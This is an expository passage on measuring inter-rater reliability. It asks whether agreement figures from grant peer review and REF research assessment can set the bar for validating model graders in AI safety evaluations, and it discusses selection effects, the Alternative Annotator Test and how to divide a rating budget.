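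Another reason for caution is that people respond to how they are graded. Traag and Waltman did not propose replacing peer review with citations, even in physics, partly because researchers might pursue a high metric instead of good research. If authors knew that a language model would grade their abstracts, they could add claims of novelty or write in a more complex style. Agreement measured on articles written before this change might then overstate how well the model grades later ones.

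## Whether figures from research assessment carry over to safety evaluations

Agreement depends on the items being judged as well as on the raters, and the same people would produce a different figure on a different set. This matters for a laboratory that collects one human label per response, because it cannot measure how closely its own raters agree and may use a figure from research assessment instead. If expert grant reviewers correlate with each other at only 0.24, the laboratory might conclude that a model grader that correlates with people at 0.30 is good enough for safety work. That conclusion assumes that human agreement is a fair bar and that safety is about as hard to judge as research.

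### How the choice of items changes agreement

If the variance between items and the variance of the raters' errors are both 1, single-rater reliability is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. If keeping only the better items then halves the variance between them, reliability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.33, even though the raters' errors are as large as before.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed this effect in real grant reviews. They used 72 applications to a programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) and 2,076 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most applications had three reviewers, who scored them before any discussion. Single-rater reliability across all applications was 0.37 in the AIBS set and 0.34 in the NIH set. They then ranked the applications by average score and recalculated reliability using only the top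 part of each list. When they kept fewer than about 70% of the applications, the estimate fell to zero or almost zero in both sets.

Selection does lower agreement, but their method exaggerates the fall because they selected applications using the same scores from which they calculated agreement. Some applications reach the top half only because their reviewers happened to be generous. If scores follow a normal distribution and reliability is 0.34, the method estimates zero agreement for the top half, but scores from new reviewers of the same applications would still correlate at about 0.24.

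In an earlier study, new reviewers scored 25 applications that the NIH had funded. The estimated reliability was zero, with an interval reaching up to 0.14. Other researchers cited this as evidence that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues disagree, because the study covered only funded applications, which come from roughly the top 18%. If the NIH had picked the top 18% perfectly, a reliability of 0.34 across all applications would fall to about 0.10 among the funded ones, which is inside the interval. They also show that with only two or three reviewers per application, a standard method can give an estimate of exactly zero when the true reliability is higher.

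They conclude that researchers should measure reliability on the full range of applications, because reviewers have that range in mind when they score. This is reasonable for judging reviewers in general. But a funder that uses the scores only to choose among strong applications needs to know how well reviewers agree on those, and a laboratory needs to know how well people agree on the responses its grader will label.

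REF outputs are a selected set too, because universities submit what they consider their best work. Assessors would probably agree more if they graded everything that universities publish. The Italian kappas also come from articles that universities chose to submit.

In safety evaluations, the people who build the test set can raise or lower agreement between raters by changing the share of obvious cases. Suppose two raters agree on 98% of obvious cases and 60% of borderline ones. They would agree about 94% of the time on a set with 90% obvious cases, and about 71% of the time on a set with 30%. The same raters would reach the 82% agreement in *Intent Laundering* if about 58% of the cases were obvious.

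A threshold taken from one set can therefore pass a poor grader on another. The raters described earlier have a reliability of 0.50 on the full set and 0.33 on the selected one. A grader with twice their error variance correlates with a rater at 1 / √(2 × 3), or 0.41, on the full set, so it passes there if the laboratory takes its threshold of 0.33 from the selected set. But the grader agrees with a rater less well than another rater does on both sets, at 0.41 compared with 0.50 on the full set and 0.26 compared with 0.33 on the selected one.

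It is also unclear which figure from research assessment a laboratory should use. Erosheva and colleagues list earlier grant studies with single-rater reliabilities from 0 to 0.41. In the 2022 UK trial, copies of the same article received the same grade much less often when they were graded in different fields than when they were graded in the same field. If a figure does not carry over from one REF panel to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to grading chatbot responses.

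### How the two tasks differ

Safety raters should often find it easier to agree than research assessors do. An assessor who calls an article world-leading is comparing it with other work in the field, while a safety rater applying a policy only has to decide whether a response breaks it. If raters keep disagreeing about the same kind of response, the laboratory can add a rule, but no rule can settle whether an idea is important. However, the expert Reddit moderators mentioned earlier often disagreed even about their own forum.

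REF assessors also calibrate together and settle grades as a panel, while safety raters usually work alone and researchers take the majority label. Research assessment therefore has at least two kinds of figure, one for individual reviewers and one for groups. In the grant data, reliability rises from 0.37 and 0.34 for one reviewer to 0.64 and 0.61 for the mean of three. A laboratory would reject graders as good as a person if it required them to match single raters at the group figure, and it would accept graders worse than a person if it required them to match a majority only at the individual figure.

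Agreement also depends on the number of grades. The two assessors who drew grades at random matched on 37% of REF outputs. They would match on 54% if they recorded only whether an output earned four stars, and on 96% if they recorded only whether it earned at least two. Fewer grades can also lower a chance-corrected figure. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24 and they instead report only whether each application is in the better half, their kappa will be about 0.15, assuming normally distributed scores, even though their opinions of the applications are the same.

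A laboratory can sometimes check which judgments are correct, by running code to see whether an attack works or asking a chemist whether instructions would produce the intended substance. Erosheva and colleagues note that peer review has no accepted standard of this kind, and that researchers dispute whether citations can serve as one. Where a laboratory can check the facts, it should score both the model grader and the human graders against them instead of relying on agreement. People may still disagree, however, about whether the policy forbids a response that would not have worked.

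### What a borrowed figure is good for

Research assessment provides strong evidence that experts differ widely on complex judgements, since reviewers in several countries have repeatedly shown low agreement despite relevant training and real money at stake. If a laboratory's experts give scores that correlate at 0.30 on long records of an AI agent's work, it should not assume that they were careless. Near-perfect agreement should prompt a check of whether the cases were obvious or the experts had discussed them. A laboratory can also use a figure from research assessment as a first guess when planning how many raters to hire.

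None of this makes the same level of agreement acceptable in a grader. Erosheva and colleagues quote researchers who call low agreement the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning" evidence against peer review. If these critics are right, a grader that only matches reviewers is not good enough either. Others reply that some disagreement is useful because funders deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, but a laboratory with one written policy may not want that diversity. Under either view, a laboratory cannot work out from the agreement figure how many mistakes it can tolerate.

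### Testing a grader against its own raters

A laboratory can get a relevant figure by having several people label a sample of its own responses. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide from such a sample whether a model can replace a person. At least three people and the grader label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the grader each match the remaining people. On each item, whichever of the two matches more of the remaining people's labels is closer, and equal matches count as a tie.

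The person's lead is the share of items on which the person is closer minus the share on which the grader is. A one-sided t-test checks whether this lead is smaller than an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The grader passes if the test shows a lead smaller than ε for at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple tests.

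Suppose three experts and a model grader each label 100 responses safe or unsafe. With only two labels, the grader is closer than an expert to the other two experts when that expert disagrees with everyone else, and the expert is closer when all three experts disagree with the grader. Say all three experts disagree with the grader on 15 responses, expert A disagrees with everyone else on 8, B on 5 and C on 2, and everyone agrees on the other 70.

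| Expert left out | Grader closer | Expert closer | Tie | Expert's lead | p-value, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 15 | 77 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| C | 2 | 15 | 83 | 0.13 | 0.039 |

The grader beats A and B. It does not beat C, because its p-value for that comparison is not below the threshold of about 0.027 that the correction requires. Beating two of the three is enough, so the grader passes even though it contradicted three unanimous experts on 15% of the responses. With an ε of 0.1, it would not beat A, B or C.

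The choice of ε can therefore decide whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models from 2024, the models failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3. They base their suggested values mainly on how expensive and reliable the human annotators are, so a model gets the largest allowance when it replaces experts. They accept that the consequences of mistakes can justify a smaller ε, and that high-stakes uses may need a stricter pass mark. A laboratory that checks for dangerous responses has good reason to choose a smaller ε and a stricter pass mark before it sees the results.

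Because ties favour neither side, the test is also lenient when one label dominates. If the experts unanimously call 6 of 100 responses unsafe and the other 94 safe, a grader that always answers "safe" will pass with an ε of 0.2. Something similar happened with the SummEval news summaries, where experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed on consistency. But its scores across all four qualities correlated with the experts' at only 0.12, the lowest of the six models tested on these summaries.

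Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels. The 6 unsafe responses together then count as much as the 94 safe ones, and the grader that always answers "safe" fails.

A laboratory may fully trust the judgement of only one person, such as whoever wrote its policy. The test can then measure how closely the grader and several less expert raters each match that person's labels. Weak raters would make this version easy to pass, and Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to describe the raters and report how well they agreed.

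The later test by Omar and colleagues does not need the same people to label every item, but they recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which the safety conversations in DICES-350 barely reach. In their simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above that level. With 100 items and four possible labels, the test accepted 88% of simulated graders that were more accurate than the people. With 200 items, it accepted 98%. Tasks with two labels, such as safe and unsafe, need more items.

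Omar and colleagues also checked their test on images with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can find accurate graders, but people were 94% accurate on these images. Safety raters may share many more mistakes with one another, and the test cannot detect mistakes that the grader shares with them.

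Either test can settle whether a grader is an adequate substitute for one more rater from the same pool. The laboratory needs other measurements to determine whether that pool applies the right standard.

### Comparing groups and repeating labels

A laboratory can test whether there is one standard by having two groups of raters, such as policy staff and outside specialists or people from two countries, label the same responses without conferring. If both groups track the same underlying value and their errors are independent, their mean scores should correlate at about the square root of the product of their panel reliabilities, which is 0.75 for reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. An observed correlation near 0.75 would support using a single reference. A correlation of 0.40 would mean that the underlying values the two groups track correlate at only about 0.53, so no grader could fully satisfy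 both groups.

The experts and crowdworkers who rated the SummEval summaries are an extreme case, because each panel was internally consistent but the two panels' scores were almost unrelated. A laboratory that finds such a gap between groups should first look for differences in their instructions or information, since these can lead groups with the same values to give different scores.

If the dispute is about whether disagreement within a group lasts, the laboratory can ask the same people to label some responses again. It can mix the old responses into a new batch several weeks later, so that raters are less likely to remember them. It needs a fair number of repeats, because even with 100, a self-contradiction rate of 10% has an interval of about 6% to 17%.

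### Dividing the budget between responses and raters

How many people should label each response depends on what the laboratory wants to estimate. If it wants an accurate reference score for each response, it can work backwards from the formula for panel reliability. To reach a panel reliability of 0.75, the number of raters must be at least

k = 3(1 − R1) / R1

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, uses this rule. In an earlier collection of drawings, single-rater reliability was 0.39, so five raters per drawing would have been enough. The drawings typically had eight, which gave a panel reliability of 0.84. If single-rater reliability were 0.24, as it was for the UK grant reviewers, the rule would require ten. *PainterBench* plans a pilot in which people rate 30 drawings, instead of relying on the earlier figure. It also plans for 12 ratings per drawing to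 allow for the lower end of the estimated reliability.

If the laboratory wants only an overall rate, it should label more responses instead. With B ratings in total and K per response, and with independent errors, the variance of the overall average is

(K × variance between responses + error variance) / B

This variance is smallest when K, the number of ratings per response, is 1. If the two variances are equal, collecting three ratings per response doubles it. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same for human ratings used to rank systems, where one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

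Measuring human agreement requires at least two ratings per response. If the total number of ratings is fixed and errors follow a normal distribution, about 1 + 1/R1 ratings per response give the most precise estimate of single-rater reliability, R1. That is three ratings when R1 is 0.50 and five when it is 0.24.

Some research recommends far more raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings based on real datasets, including toxicity ratings of comments. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference between two models in their average distance from the human mean. When they instead counted the items on which each model was closer to people, adding items helped more than adding raters. A small change in an item's human mean seldom changes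 which model is closer, although it always changes the distance.

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as independent, but a strict rater is strict on every response. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using DICES-350, in which the same people rated every conversation. They compared a simulated model that answered like the human raters with one whose answers they altered at random 30% of the time. They needed about 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, to detect the difference in how often each model's majority label matched the human majority. When they altered only 20% of the answers and tracked who gave each rating, even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

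On another set of toxic comments, one rating per comment was best for the same measure, so the best way to divide the ratings also depends on the data. Pandita and colleagues note that most studies collect three to five ratings per item. If the same three people rate every response, labelling more responses will not average out their shared strictness. A laboratory that wants its result to hold for other raters should spread the work over more people.

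A laboratory may also need fewer human labels if it chooses which responses people read. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) first measures how well a grader agrees with several other models on all the items, which needs no human labels. It then draws 20 random subsets and gives people the one where this agreement is closest to the overall figure to label. Compared with using a random subset, this reduced the average error in estimating the grader's agreement with people by 18.7%, and achieved the same accuracy with about a third fewer human labels.

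The method works only if a subset that is typical for the models is also fairly typical for people. If the models all miss the same kind of harm, their scores cannot show whether a subset contains too much or too little of it. In that case, the laboratory would do better to have people label a random sample.
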